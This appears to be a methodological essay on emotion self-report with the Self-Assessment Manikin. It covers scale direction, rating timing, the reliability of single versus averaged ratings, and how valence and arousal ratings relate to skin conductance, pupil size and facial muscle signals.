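Betella and Verschure also say that the slider needs no written instructions, but their experiment did not test this. The slider group read the standard IAPS instructions, with the passages about SAM removed and a line added asking them to show how they actually felt while watching.

### Have the old picture norms expired?

The same experiment produced the new SAM ratings. Their correlation with the old arousal norms was weak (0.58), which Betella and Verschure attribute to desensitisation. Among the 204 pictures with the highest arousal norms, the correlation was 0.02.

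The figure of 0.02 is less dramatic than it looks. The norms of those 204 pictures had a standard deviation of only 0.35, compared with 1.15 for the whole library, and pictures that barely differ are hard to put in the same order twice. If $r$ is the correlation in the whole library and $u$ the ratio of the two standard deviations, the correlation to expect in the narrow group is roughly

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

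With $r=0.58$ and $u=0.35/1.15\approx0.30$, this gives about 0.21. So the narrow range accounts for most of the drop from 0.58 to 0.02, though probably not all of it.

The fall in average arousal for these pictures, from 6.48 to 5.82, needs similar care. Suppose that the average for the whole library had stayed at 4.81 and the ratings were as spread out as before. A correlation of 0.58 would then predict a new average of

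$$4.81 + 0.58\,(6.48-4.81) \approx 5.78$$

for the pictures that used to score highest, which is almost exactly what Betella and Verschure found. On those assumptions, calm pictures would have become more arousing to the same degree, which desensitisation does not predict. The decisive evidence would be a fall across the whole library, but the averages that Betella and Verschure compare are those of the most arousing pictures.

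The raters and the setting had changed too. The original instructions mention a booklet and a projector, while the new raters saw each picture on half of a browser page, at a time and place of their choosing. Betella and Verschure reply that the pleasure ratings matched the old norms, so their method must have been sound. The match is good evidence that the raters did not click carelessly, but the setting could still have affected arousal alone. A mutilated body is obviously unpleasant even in a small picture on a laptop, but it may be much less shocking.

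Desensitisation is still a possible explanation, and Betella and Verschure cite two earlier studies that also had trouble reproducing the arousal norms. Showing the same pictures to similar people on a projector and in a browser would help to separate the explanations. Until someone does this, it makes sense to choose pictures using the arousal norms and then collect new ratings from the people in the study.

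### Which end is 9?

In Lang's original layout, as Sainz-de-Baranda Andujar and colleagues describe it, the happiest figure, the most excited figure and the smallest figure, which represents the least control, are all on the left. If the rows are numbered from left to right, a 1 therefore means the most happiness or excitement but the least control. DEAP, the music-video dataset, reverses the valence and arousal rows so that they run from negative to positive and from calm to excited. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *When Lights Can Breathe*, use the original order and scores from 1 to 9, but do not specify which end of each row counts as 1.

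Published scores run in both directions:

| Study | Points | A high valence score means | A high arousal score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yousefi and Amani Rad | 9 | Pleasant | Aroused |
| Moura and colleagues | 9 | Positive | Aroused |
| Schurig and colleagues | 9 | Happy | Excited |
| Siepsiak and colleagues | 5 | Negative | Calm |

In the misophonia study, the arousal instruction describes the first picture as very calm and the last as bursting with arousal, which suggests that high scores mean high arousal. The caption to the arousal results gives the opposite rule, so a researcher who relied on the instruction alone would get the direction wrong.

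Subtracting a score $x$ from $k+1$ reverses it on a scale with $k$ points. Doubling a five-point score and subtracting 1 stretches it to the nine-point range. A valence score of 2 from Siepsiak and colleagues becomes 4 after reversal and 7 after stretching, which is fairly pleasant. Without the conversion, the 2 would look like strong displeasure on a nine-point scale.

Forgetting this step can ruin a merged dataset. Suppose that arousal ratings rise by $b$ points for each unit of some bodily signal, and that a share $p$ of the recordings has reversed labels. If the recordings are otherwise alike, the slope in the merged data is

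$$b_{\text{merged}} = (1-p)\,b + p\,(-b) = (1-2p)\,b$$

If a fifth of the labels are reversed, the relation between the signal and the labels shrinks to 60% of its true size. If half are reversed, the relation disappears, and a model using that signal can do no better than predict the average for everyone. The average may still look normal, because reversing a nine-point scale leaves a 5 unchanged.

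### When to ask, and how often

If a rating will be used to label a recording, participants should give it straight after the clip. Moura and colleagues asked women to rate a feeling from the time of their illness, on average almost ten years after diagnosis. Such ratings may suit research on how people remember an illness, but they would be poor labels for heartbeat recordings. A rating taken before the first clip, as in Wang and colleagues' study, also helps researchers distinguish a bad mood on arrival from a reaction to the film.

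Even a rating given promptly reduces the whole clip to one number. In film-clip experiments in the early 1990s, the psychologists Barbara Fredrickson and Daniel Kahneman found that people's overall judgements depended mainly on the most intense moment and the ending (the peak-end rule) and very little on duration (duration neglect).

Suppose a viewer feels mildly pleased (valence 6) for the first 50 seconds of a one-minute clip and horrified (valence 2) for the last ten. Her average valence is about 5.3. If she rates the clip by its most intense moment and its ending, she will mark 2. She would give the same rating if the pleasant part had lasted an hour or if she had felt horrified throughout. Her 2 is an honest summary of the clip, but it is four points too low for the first 50 seconds.

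AffectTracker records ratings continuously. While watching a film in a virtual-reality headset, viewers move a thumb over a touchpad, left and right for valence and up and down for arousal, and the program stores the position 20 times a second. Fourcade and colleagues compared these traces with a single rating given on the same touchpad after the film.

In the first study, 51 people watched four one-minute videos chosen to keep their feelings steady, including ones of resting puppies and a haunted house. The average of each trace correlated with the single rating at 0.93 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. In the second study, 62 seated participants watched an eventful 23-minute sequence, and the correlations fell to 0.56 for arousal and 0.19 for valence, the latter not statistically distinguishable from zero.

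Part of this fall comes from the studies' designs. The first study pooled four very different videos, so the correlation mostly reflects differences between the videos, such as puppies being more pleasant than haunted houses. In the second, everyone saw the same sequence, so the correlation reflects only differences between people. Comparing the two studies therefore exaggerates the effect of length.

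Arousal averaged −0.19 during the long sequence, on a scale from −1 to 1, but the single ratings given afterwards averaged 0.33. On a nine-point scale, these values would be 4.2 and 6.3. People remembered the experience as considerably more arousing than it had been on average, as one would expect if intense moments affect the later rating more than others do.

Fourcade and colleagues' other results fit the peak-end rule less well. In the long sequence, the average of the arousal trace predicted the single arousal rating better than the trace's highest point (0.38) or last point (0.14) did. But the sequence ended with 90 seconds of an uneventful space station scene, so it was a weak test of how endings affect the single rating.

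Participants found continuous rating more distracting than watching without rating, at about 1.5 compared with 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 6. Fourcade and colleagues also had to discard the first five seconds of each trace, while people settled, and they note that rating a feeling may dampen it. But the ratings after the one-minute videos were equivalent whether or not people had been tracking their feelings, so the interference was probably small. A single SAM rating is adequate for a short, steady clip. A long film or one with a twist requires either continuous rating or stopping for a rating after each scene, unless the study only needs to know how people sum up the experience.

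### A short protocol

1. Choose clips that hold one mood for about a minute, and split longer ones where the mood changes.
2. Put the low end of every row on the left, label both ends in words and leave out the technical headings.
3. Ask for the participant's own feeling during the clip, and explain how that differs from what the clip shows.
4. Practise on four items that cover the valence-arousal plane, then ask the participant to explain the arousal row.
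5. Take a baseline rating, then one rating straight after each clip, with a pause or a simple task before the next. Vary the order of clips between participants.
6. Store the raw marks with an image of the scale, the exact instructions and a note of what 1 and 9 mean in each row.

A pilot with about ten people is usually enough to reveal the worst mistakes, if someone plots the pilot data before collecting the rest.

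| Sign in the data | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Clips that nearly everyone enjoys average below 5 for valence | Valence scores run backwards |
| Arousal plotted against valence forms an upside-down V | Arousal scores run backwards |
| Arousal rises in step with valence, and revolting clips score as calm | Participants read arousal as liking |
| Arousal scores for one clip pile up at both ends | Participants read the row in different ways |
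| Almost all scores are odd numbers | Participants do not use the gaps between figures |
| One person gives the same marks to every clip, or answers almost instantly | The person is not paying attention |

The correlation between valence and arousal is a poor check on whether the rows were numbered in the right direction, because numbering Lang's original layout from left to right reverses both rows and leaves their correlation unchanged. The correlation between valence and dominance is more useful, because the dominance row runs the other way. In Bradley and Lang's data, pictures that scored high on pleasure also scored high on dominance, so a strong negative correlation between the two in a new set of picture ratings suggests that someone numbered one of these rows from the wrong end.

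## How much error a single rating carries

A student watches a clip of a dog greeting its owner and marks valence 7. If she watches it again a week later, she might mark 8. Her neighbour, who dislikes dogs, marks 4, which may accurately report his response rather than reflect error. Estimating the error in a rating therefore starts with separating variation in one person's repeated ratings from differences between people.

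### Four sources of variation

Write $y_{ijr}$ for the rating that person $i$ gives to clip $j$ on occasion $r$. It is the sum of an overall average $\mu$ and four deviations from it:

$$y_{ijr} = \mu + p_i + s_j + (ps)_{ij} + e_{ijr}$$

If the four deviations are independent, their variances add up to the total variance. The numbers in this table are invented but plausible for a nine-point scale.

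| Part | Where the differences come from | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Person, $\sigma^2_P$ | Some people mark higher than others whatever they watch | 0.5 |
| Stimulus, $\sigma^2_S$ | People in general like some clips more than others | 1.2 |
| Person by stimulus, $\sigma^2_{PS}$ | One person likes one clip more or less than the two parts above predict | 1.6 |
| Residual, $\sigma^2_E$ | The same person marks the same clip differently another time | 1.2 |

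The neighbour's aversion to dogs belongs to the person-by-stimulus part, and the student's change from 7 to 8 belongs to the residual.

An intraclass correlation (ICC) divides systematic variance by systematic variance plus error variance. For a researcher who wants to tell clips apart from one person's ratings, only the stimulus part is systematic:

$$\text{ICC}_S = \frac{\sigma^2_S}{\sigma^2_S + \sigma^2_{PS} + \sigma^2_E} = \frac{1.2}{1.2+1.6+1.2} = 0.30$$

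The formula leaves out $\sigma^2_P$ because a generous rater who sees every clip raises all the ratings equally, without changing the clips' order. If different people rate different clips, a clip can look pleasant just because its raters were generous. In that case $\sigma^2_P$ belongs in the denominator too, and the ICC falls to about 0.27.

To separate the person-by-stimulus part from the residual, the same person must rate the same clip at least twice. Research on taste does this routinely. *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* had people judge artworks and faces in two sessions, to distinguish lasting private preferences from slips that would not recur. With only one rating per person and clip, nobody can tell whether the neighbour's 4 reflects a dislike of dogs or a mistake.

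### Five rounds of the same wins and losses

In *Chasing consistency*, Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues (2023) had 1,398 people play an online game of chance with repeated outcomes. Each person chose one of four doors 140 times and rated how they felt after each choice. Each door hid a win or loss of 10 to 50 pence, and everyone finished with £5. Participants believed the outcomes were random, but the researchers had fixed a sequence of 28 outcomes for each person, half of them wins, and ran it five times in the same order.

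Each person used one of six scales, none of which was SAM. The scales came in three formats: a single line from very negative to very positive, a pair of lines for positive and negative feeling, and a grid that records both feelings with one click. Each format had a continuous and a discrete version. The discrete single line had nine points, while the discrete pair of lines and grid had five points for each feeling. All six scales measured either overall valence or positive and negative feeling separately, and none measured arousal.

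| What people rated | ICC for telling people apart | ICC for telling outcomes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Positive feeling | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Negative feeling | 0.37 | 0.46 |

These figures for a single rating are not high, considering that the outcomes ranged from losing 50 pence to winning 50 pence. Vanhasbroeck and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people react to the same outcome, and estimate that this person-by-outcome part makes up about half of the total variance.

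That share seems too large, because it does not fit their own ICCs. Let $N$ be the person-by-outcome part and the residual together. For valence, an ICC of 0.34 for people implies a person variance of $0.52N$, and an ICC of 0.58 for outcomes implies an outcome variance of $1.38N$. The share of $N$ in the total is then

$$\frac{N}{N + 0.52N + 1.38N} \approx 0.34$$

so the person-by-outcome part cannot be more than about a third. Even for negative feeling, the same sum gives only 41%. A likely explanation is a confusion of standard deviations with variances. The value reported for the person-by-outcome part, 0.11 to 0.12, is about half the standard deviation of the valence ratings, which was 0.20 to 0.24. Squaring the ratio would bring the share of variance down to roughly a quarter, which is still a lot of personal difference in reactions to something as simple as 50 pence.

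For each round, the team also estimated how strongly each person's feelings varied with the money. These slopes agreed well from round to round (ICC 0.84), partly because each one draws on 28 ratings and partly because differences between people now count as signal. The team concluded from this that at least 16% of the variation is measurement error, but that figure describes the error in a slope rather than in a single rating.

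The format of the scale hardly mattered. Continuous scales were no more consistent than scales with separate points, so a slider would probably be little more consistent than SAM's nine points. The pair of lines distinguished between people somewhat better than the other formats, by about 0.1. People found the single line easiest to use.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to film clips and SAM. Someone who has just lost 50 pence knows that this is the worst possible result and can mark the low end of the scale without feeling much, which would make the ratings more consistent than the feelings. But a loss may also feel different after 130 doors, and the analysis would count that real change as error.

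Studies of daily life, in which people rate their mood several times a day, attribute 10% to 50% of the variation in ratings to error, according to a summary by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues. The range may be wide partly because the researchers running these studies do not know what happened to people between ratings, so they have trouble telling a change of mood from a careless answer.

To see what such percentages mean on a nine-point scale, take ratings with a standard deviation of 2. The typical size of the error is the standard deviation times the square root of the error share:

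$$2\sqrt{0.10} \approx 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2\sqrt{0.50} \approx 1.4$$

About 95% of errors fall within two standard errors of measurement. A rating of 7 therefore represents a true value between 6 and 8 if the standard error is at the low end of its range, but the true value could be anywhere from about 4 to the top of the scale if it is at the high end.

### Why averages look so good

When $n$ people rate a clip and the researcher averages their marks, the stimulus part stays as it was, while the person-by-stimulus and residual parts shrink to one $n$th of their size. If $r$ is the reliability of one rating, the reliability of the average is

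$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

Psychologists call this the Spearman-Brown formula. With the reliability of 0.30 from the invented example and 78 raters, it gives

$$R_{78} = \frac{78 \times 0.30}{1 + 77 \times 0.30} = \frac{23.4}{24.1} \approx 0.97$$

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average, if one rating has 0.30 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.77 |
| 21 | 0.90 |
| 78 | 0.97 |

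Bradley and Lang had 78 students, so their near-perfect correlations between averages are compatible with quite poor individual marks.

Real data show the same contrast. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, people rated the beauty of photographs from OASIS, a free picture library. The averages of two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.976, but individual people's ratings correlated with one another at only about 0.40. In *Sensing Emotion in Voices*, valence ratings of vocal sounds reached an ICC of 0.99, but this is the reliability of the average of 562 raters. By the formula, a single rating would need a reliability of only 0.15 to produce that figure.

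Readers can't interpret an ICC unless the paper specifies whether it refers to a single rating or to an average, and how many ratings the average includes. Authors often write ICC(2,1) or ICC(3,1) for a single rating and ICC(2,k) or ICC(3,k) for an average of $k$ ratings.

### No single figure for SAM

With the same four variances from the invented example, the reliability of one rating differs greatly depending on whether it is used to label the clip or the neighbour. The neighbour's dislike of dogs is error in a label for the clip, but it is part of what a label for the neighbour is meant to capture.

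| What the rating is for | Systematic | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out which clips people in general like | $S$ | $PS$, $E$ | 0.30 |
| Following one person's feelings from clip to clip | $S$, $PS$ | $E$ | 0.70 |
| Finding out which of several viewers liked one clip more | $P$, $PS$ | $E$ | 0.64 |
| Finding out who generally gives high marks | $P$ | $PS$, $E$ | 0.15 |

A normative rating needs many raters because most of the variation between people's marks counts as error. For a response label, less of that variation is error, but averaging can't reduce it. The roughly 30% that remains error also limits how closely a model can match the labels.

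The choice of stimuli also changes the figures. If the researcher in the example replaced the clips with uniformly mild ones, so that $\sigma^2_S$ fell from 1.2 to 0.3, the reliability for telling clips apart would drop from 0.30 to about 0.10, even if the participants rated just as carefully. Using clips that differ widely in emotional content, such as kittens and car crashes, would raise it. So a statement such as "SAM has a reliability of 0.9" is incomplete without the people, the stimuli and the purpose.

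### Valence and arousal when people rate twice

In *Reliability of web-based affective auditory stimulus presentation*, Seow and Hauser (2021) had 84 people rate 15 sounds online, from a piano melody to a woman's scream. Participants heard each sound twice at full volume and twice at a lower one. They rated how the sound made them feel on sliders from 0 to 100. The arousal slider ran from very sleepy to very awake.

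| Comparison | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Different people's ratings of the same sounds (ICC) | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| One person's two sets of ratings, correlated across sounds | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Two ratings of one sound at full volume, correlated across people | 0.70 | 0.66 |

The correlations across sounds are high partly because some sounds, such as a scream and a piano, are easy to tell apart. For response labels, the correlations across people are more informative because everyone heard the same sound, which leaves only the differences between listeners. Those differences repeated fairly well for valence and almost as well for arousal. Arousal differs from valence mainly in that people disagree with each other more about it.

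This fits the many definitions of arousal in use. If one listener takes it to mean wakefulness and another takes it to mean intensity of feeling, each can give a stimulus the same rating every time and still disagree with the other. Their disagreement adds to the person and person-by-stimulus variance but not to the residual. Arousal ratings would then be much worse than valence ratings as norms but only slightly worse as labels for one person, if that person keeps to one meaning.

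*Reliability of the sliding scale for collecting affective responses to words* (Imbault, Shore and Kuperman, 2018) reports lower figures for valence. Participants saw a word at one end of a line and moved a small human figure, which stood for themselves, as close to the word as they liked. The task resembles SAM only in using a manikin. When 52 students responded to 125 words twice within an hour, the two responses to a word correlated across students at 0.60 on average. When 36 other students responded to 250 words twice, a week apart, the average correlation was 0.44.

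People who rate an item again within an hour may remember their first answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Over a week, their reaction to a word may really change. The shorter interval is probably the better guide for labelling a recording, because the label only has to be right for the moment recorded. Across the words and sounds, between 30% and 56% of the differences between people's valence ratings of one item did not repeat.

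Each student's overall sensitivity to pleasant and unpleasant words was steadier, at 0.80 within the hour and 0.75 after a week. Like the slopes in the door game, this measure pools many responses.

For pictures, researchers more often report the reliability of averages, but solving the Spearman-Brown formula for $r$ recovers an estimate for one rating:

$$r = \frac{R_n}{n-(n-1)R_n}$$

*Beyond traditional stimuli* tested AI-generated images meant to be unpleasant or neutral, and reports ICCs of 0.988 for valence and 0.935 for arousal for the average of 43 raters. These correspond to only about 0.66 and 0.25 for a single rating. *Measuring Implicit Attitudes Toward Digital Health Technologies in Older Adults* reports 0.99 for valence and 0.77 for arousal for the average of what appear to be 20 raters, or about 0.83 and 0.14 for a single rating.

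Arousal ratings are sometimes nearly as consistent as valence ratings. When 12 people rated the photographs for the workplace scale of Liu and colleagues, their consistency was 0.937 for valence and 0.929 for arousal, equivalent to about 0.55 and 0.52 for a single rater. The set included many pictures at both low and high arousal, whereas a set of unpleasant and neutral images is bound to vary more in valence than in arousal. Arousal's reputation for unreliability may come partly from the pictures researchers choose.

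Evidence from SAM itself is consistent with this but less informative about individual marks. In *Affective Norms for Italian Words in Older Adults* (2017), older Italians rated words with SAM on paper. The average ratings from two halves of the group agreed closely, and the averages also agreed with earlier norms, especially for valence. This supports using SAM for word norms but, as the 78-rater example shows, does not show how reliable one person's mark is.

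Measuring a rater's consistency requires the difference between each person's two ratings, but some papers offer weaker evidence, a comparison of group averages, as proof. *The French Affective Images of Climate Change (FAICC)* showed each of 211 participants one image twice and found no significant difference between the average first and second ratings. This test can detect drift, for instance from boredom, but the averages would also have been identical if half of the participants had gone up by three points and the other half down by three.

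### Habits of scale use

The variance between people mixes real differences in feeling with differences in how they use a scale. In *Accuracy and Consistency of Visual Analog Scales in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, Cloos, Siepe and colleagues (2025) studied 3,761 Norwegian adults who signed up to rate their feelings on their phones four times a day for 30 days. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants which point on each slider they would choose if they felt neutral.

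On 100-point scales, 82% of people placed neutral within five points of the middle when the scale measured happiness, and 89% did when it ran from very bad to very good. Among the rest, the point they chose correlated at 0.71 to 0.73 with their own average rating over the month. Someone in this group who usually marked 70, for example, tended to think of 70 as neutral.

Cheerful people may treat their usual state as neutral, or some people may use the upper part of the scale regardless of mood. Either way, two viewers who feel neither good nor bad about a clip can mark 5 and 7 on SAM, and nothing in their bodies would let a model predict the difference. SAM's middle figure may keep the neutral point more consistent than an unmarked line does, though this is a guess.

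Error in ratings seems to come mostly from deciding what to mark, and much less from clumsiness in marking it. When Cloos and colleagues asked people to set a slider to exactly 31 in one attempt, 87% landed between 30 and 32.

### Ratings from different countries

The French participants' averages for 100 climate images correlated with those of American students at 0.92 for valence but only 0.43 for arousal. Unreliable averages could explain some of the gap. If the arousal averages in both countries had a reliability of 0.77, like those of the 20 raters above, the correlation between the underlying averages would be about

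$$\frac{0.43}{\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.77}} \approx 0.56$$

which is still well below the figure for valence. Culture may be responsible for the rest, but so may translation, since "arousal" is hard enough to define in one language.

*Affective reactions differ between Chinese and American healthy young adults* compared SAM ratings of 816 IAPS pictures by Chinese participants with the American norms. The procedure could explain at least some of the difference. The Chinese participants viewed each picture for four seconds and had six seconds to rate it, so the whole series took 136 minutes, not counting two breaks. The American norms came from groups who each rated about 60 pictures. Someone who has already seen 700 pictures, many of them gruesome, may well find the next one less exciting than a fresh viewer would, whatever their nationality.

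It seems safe to borrow valence norms from another country for a rough choice of clips. Arousal norms need checking with local raters first.

### People who cannot tell, and people who do not try

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Someone with it could mark the middle of the scale when unsure, rate a clip from what they know about it, or rate the same clip differently on different occasions. Only the last of these would show up as residual error, because a person who always marks 5, or always gives funerals a 2, would look perfectly reliable.

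Direct evidence on alexithymia and SAM is scarce. Opladen, Tanck and colleagues (2023), in *Body exposure and vocal analysis*, warn that poor introspection can bias self-reports but did not measure it. Seow and Hauser found no relation between people's consistency and their scores for anxiety or obsessive-compulsive symptoms, but these problems differ from alexithymia, and their sample of 84 people was too small to rule out a small effect. A study that depends on individual labels could include a short alexithymia questionnaire and check whether high scorers' ratings are less consistent or closer to the norms.

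Completion time may help identify careless answers. In *Investigating the Reliability of Self-report Data in the Wild*, Gao, Rahaman and colleagues (2021) collected 488 reports of engagement in class from 23 school students and asked the students how confident they were in their answers. Faster reports tended to come with lower confidence, so the team suggests using completion time to give some labels less weight. This is sensible, but the confidence question was optional and started at "moderately confident", so a student in a hurry could leave it there. The true link between speed and low confidence may therefore be stronger than the one they measured.

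A few careless ratings noticeably reduce reliability. Suppose that a random tenth of the ratings in the invented example are guesses, spread evenly from 1 to 9. Two people's ratings of the same clip are then both genuine in only 81% of cases, and the guesses add variance. The reliability for telling clips apart drops from 0.30 to about 0.23.

One easy precaution is to ask participants at the end, after settling payment, whether the researchers should use their data. In the door game, ten people said no.

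### The alphas of 0.98 and 0.63

Papers that use SAM often support it by citing two values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently several items measure the same thing. Opladen and colleagues give 0.98 for arousal and 0.63 for valence. Qiao, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Emotional Responses to the Spatial Quality of Urban Green Spaces*, give 0.98 for valence and 0.63 for arousal. Both papers cite Backs, da Silva and Han (2005), who had 21 younger and 21 older adults rate IAPS pictures with SAM. Valence ratings were less consistent than arousal ratings in both age groups, so the 0.98 must belong to arousal, and Qiao and colleagues have swapped the two values.

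This is an odd result, given that valence does better in nearly every other comparison. The explanation lies in what alpha measures. For $k$ items with variances $\sigma^2_m$, and a variance $\sigma^2_T$ for people's total scores, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_m \sigma^2_m}{\sigma^2_T}\right)$$

SAM has one item per dimension, so $k=1$ and Cronbach's alpha is undefined for a single rating because its formula divides by $k-1$. Anyone who reports an alpha for SAM has treated something else as the items, and there are at least three candidates.

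| Treated as items | What a high alpha means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures or sounds | People who give one a high mark tend to give the others high marks too | Seow and Hauser: 0.93 for valence, 0.94 for arousal |
| Raters | Raters put the pictures in a similar order | Liu and colleagues: 0.937 and 0.929 |
| Occasions | People keep their places relative to each other over time | Probably Opladen and colleagues' own data: 0.89 and 0.90 |

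Opladen and colleagues had women rate their feelings before, during and after a mirror-like exercise in which they looked at their own bodies. A low alpha could therefore have meant that the exercise affected some women more than others. Qiao and colleagues report alphas of 0.837 for valence and 0.834 for arousal from 34 people who watched 15 videos of parks, but they don't say what they used as items.

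The 2005 figures are for internal consistency, which suggests that the pictures were treated as the items. Alpha is then high when some people rate every picture high and others rate every picture low. That is plausible for arousal, since an excitable person may find both the roller coaster and the snake exciting. It is much less plausible for valence, because a person with strong feelings will rate pleasant pictures higher and unpleasant ones lower than others do, and the two tendencies cancel out in the total score.

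Data from Postzich, Blask and colleagues (2016), in *Timeless*, show this cancelling. Their 302 students each rated 30 positive and 30 negative pictures for valence, on a slider from −100 to 100. Students' averages had a standard deviation of 19.5 for the positive pictures and 16.1 for the negative ones. If the two averages were unrelated, the average over all 60 pictures would have a standard deviation of

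$$\frac{\sqrt{19.5^2+16.1^2}}{2} \approx 12.6$$

but it was only about 7.4. That implies a correlation of roughly −0.7 between how highly a student rated the positive pictures and how highly the same student rated the negative ones. Seow and Hauser met the same problem. Their software found that the ratings of seven pleasant presentations ran against the rest and reversed them before it calculated the alpha of 0.93.

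With about 90 pictures as items, an alpha of 0.98 requires an average correlation of only 0.35 between the ratings of any two pictures, so it does not show that a single arousal rating is nearly free of error. The 0.63 for valence does not show that people rate valence carelessly, either. Neither figure establishes the reliability of labels collected from a different group with different clips.

It is not hard to collect something better. A researcher can repeat a few clips for every participant, with enough other clips in between that people are unlikely to remember their first marks. If $d$ is the difference between a person's two marks for the same clip, the residual variance is

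$$\sigma^2_E = \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{2}$$

because each difference contains the error of two ratings. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the residual variance is about 1.1, and a typical single mark is off by about one point on the nine-point scale.

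## Checking ratings against physiological signals

Even consistent ratings may reflect what a person believes about a clip rather than what they feel. Bodily signals offer a check independent of the scale. If a student's palms sweat more during clips she marks 7 for arousal than during those she marks 3, she is less likely to be reporting only a belief. Coherence is psychologists' term for how closely reported feeling, behaviour and bodily response rise and fall together.

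### What each signal records

Researchers usually pair facial muscle activity, the startle blink and heart rate with valence, and skin conductance and pupil size with arousal. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), describes this grouping.

| Signal | What the equipment measures | Expected pattern |
|---|---|---|
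| Frown muscle (corrugator, at the eyebrow) | Electrical activity in the muscle | Rises with unpleasant feelings |
| Smile muscle (zygomatic, in the cheek) | Electrical activity in the muscle | Rises with pleasant feelings |
| Startle blink | Strength of the blink after a sudden noise | Stronger with unpleasant feelings, weaker with pleasant ones |
| Skin conductance | How well the skin carries a current, which depends on sweat | Rises with arousal |
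| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | Widens with arousal |
| Heart rate | Time between heartbeats | Mixed, but often slows for unpleasant pictures |

The startle blink is the least familiar of these signals. In *Temporal stability of the emotion-modulated startle response*, Larson, Ruffalo and colleagues played students a loud 50-millisecond burst of white noise while they looked at pictures. Electrodes below the left eye measured the strength of each blink. According to Lang, emotion affects the blink because it is a defensive reflex. An unpleasant picture strengthens the reflex because the viewer is already on the defensive, and a pleasant picture weakens it.

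All of these signals also respond to things other than emotion. Pupils narrow in bright light, and palms sweat in a warm room. A faster pulse can come from more sympathetic nerve activity or less parasympathetic activity. The smile muscle can tighten for very unpleasant pictures as well as pleasant ones, perhaps because viewers grimace. *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response* reports that the subject of a picture affected every measure except heart rate, in addition to the effect of its valence. Two pictures that a viewer rates as equally unpleasant could therefore produce different amounts of frowning.

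### The 1993 picture study

*Looking at pictures* (Lang, Greenwald and colleagues, 1993) is the best-known comparison of SAM ratings with bodily signals. The researchers showed participants colour photographs for six seconds each while recording heart rate, skin conductance and activity in the frown and smile muscles. Participants rated the pictures on a computer version of SAM with scores from 0 to 29. The researchers also measured how long participants chose to look at each picture.

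The results largely matched expectations. Facial muscle activity varied with valence ratings, skin conductance varied with arousal ratings, and people looked longer at pictures they found arousing. *How many dimensions underlie physiological measures?*, a page of the Penn State textbook, adds that frown activity fell as pleasantness rose. The page also lists the startle blink among the study's measures, but *Looking at pictures* discusses startle results only from other research.

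Skin conductance best shows the strength of the link between ratings and physiological signals. For each participant, Lang's team ranked 21 pictures from least to most arousing by that person's own ratings. Skin conductance rose with rank, with a correlation of 0.81. An earlier study from the same group found 0.67.

However, only 77% of participants had a positive individual correlation, and only 33% had a statistically significant one (above 0.37 on a lenient one-sided test). Because two thirds of the individual correlations fell short of 0.37, the 0.81 must describe responses averaged over participants at each rank. Unlike in the earlier sample, skin conductance also rose with unpleasantness (a correlation of −0.52 with pleasantness), so it did not respond to arousal alone.

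Lang's team then ran a factor analysis of all the measures, using each picture's average as one data point. Two factors accounted for about two thirds of the variation. The valence factor combined pleasantness ratings, facial muscle activity and heart rate, and the arousal factor combined arousal and interest ratings, skin conductance and viewing time. This is good support for using the two SAM dimensions to describe pictures, but an analysis of averages cannot show how well one person's signals match that person's ratings.

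The team also analyzed facial muscle activity separately for each participant. Significantly more women than men showed a link between their valence ratings and their muscle activity. A model that predicts valence from frowning may therefore work less well for men.

### What an average can hide

The two percentages roughly indicate the link in a typical person. If the individual correlations follow a bell curve after Fisher's transformation, the usual one for correlations, their median has to be about 0.24 for 77% of them to lie above zero and 33% above 0.37. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for 6% of the variation in a person's skin conductance, compared with 66% for a correlation of 0.81.

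Both figures can be right. When a participant takes a deep breath or shifts in the chair, their skin conductance jumps, whatever picture is on the screen. Another participant does so during a different picture, so these jumps largely cancel in the average. If each person's correlation is $\rho$ and the rest of their variation is independent of everyone else's, the correlation for the average of $n$ people is

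$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho^2 + \dfrac{1-\rho^2}{n}}}$$

With $\rho=0.24$ and 60 people, roughly the size of the sample, this gives

$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{0.24}{\sqrt{0.058+0.016}} \approx 0.89$$

which is even higher than the 0.81 that Lang's team found. Averaging has turned a weak link in individuals into a strong one for the group, just as it produces near-perfect reliability from mediocre single ratings. The strong correlation is relevant to someone choosing pictures for an experiment. A wristband that has to estimate one wearer's arousal at one moment works with the weak one.

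### One person and one picture at a time

Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space*, analysed single trials instead of averages. They showed 51 people 56 IAPS pictures for six seconds each, and recorded pupil size, skin conductance and heart rate. After each picture, participants rated their valence and arousal on sliders from −10 to 10, with instructions to report how they actually felt, not how they thought they should feel. The arousal question was about how intense the reaction was, but the slider ran from "very calm" to "very agitated", so the scale combined intensity with activation.

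| Signal | Relation to the same person's ratings |
|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider when arousal was higher, more clearly so for pleasant feelings |
| Skin conductance | Higher when arousal was higher or valence lower, but neither rating was significant with both in the model |
| Heart rate | Slowed when feelings were more negative, and arousal was not significant once valence was in the model |

The link between arousal and pupil size held after the team controlled for the brightness of the pictures. But the coefficient for brightness (−0.96) was more than twice as large in magnitude as that for arousal (0.36). A pupil camera would be of little use for measuring feelings in a cinema unless the software corrected for the light from the screen.

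The signals agreed poorly with each other as well. Pupil size and skin conductance are both supposed to follow arousal, but neither predicted the other from trial to trial. Heart rate predicted both, though only modestly and with large differences between people. Substituting one signal for another as the measure of bodily arousal is therefore risky.

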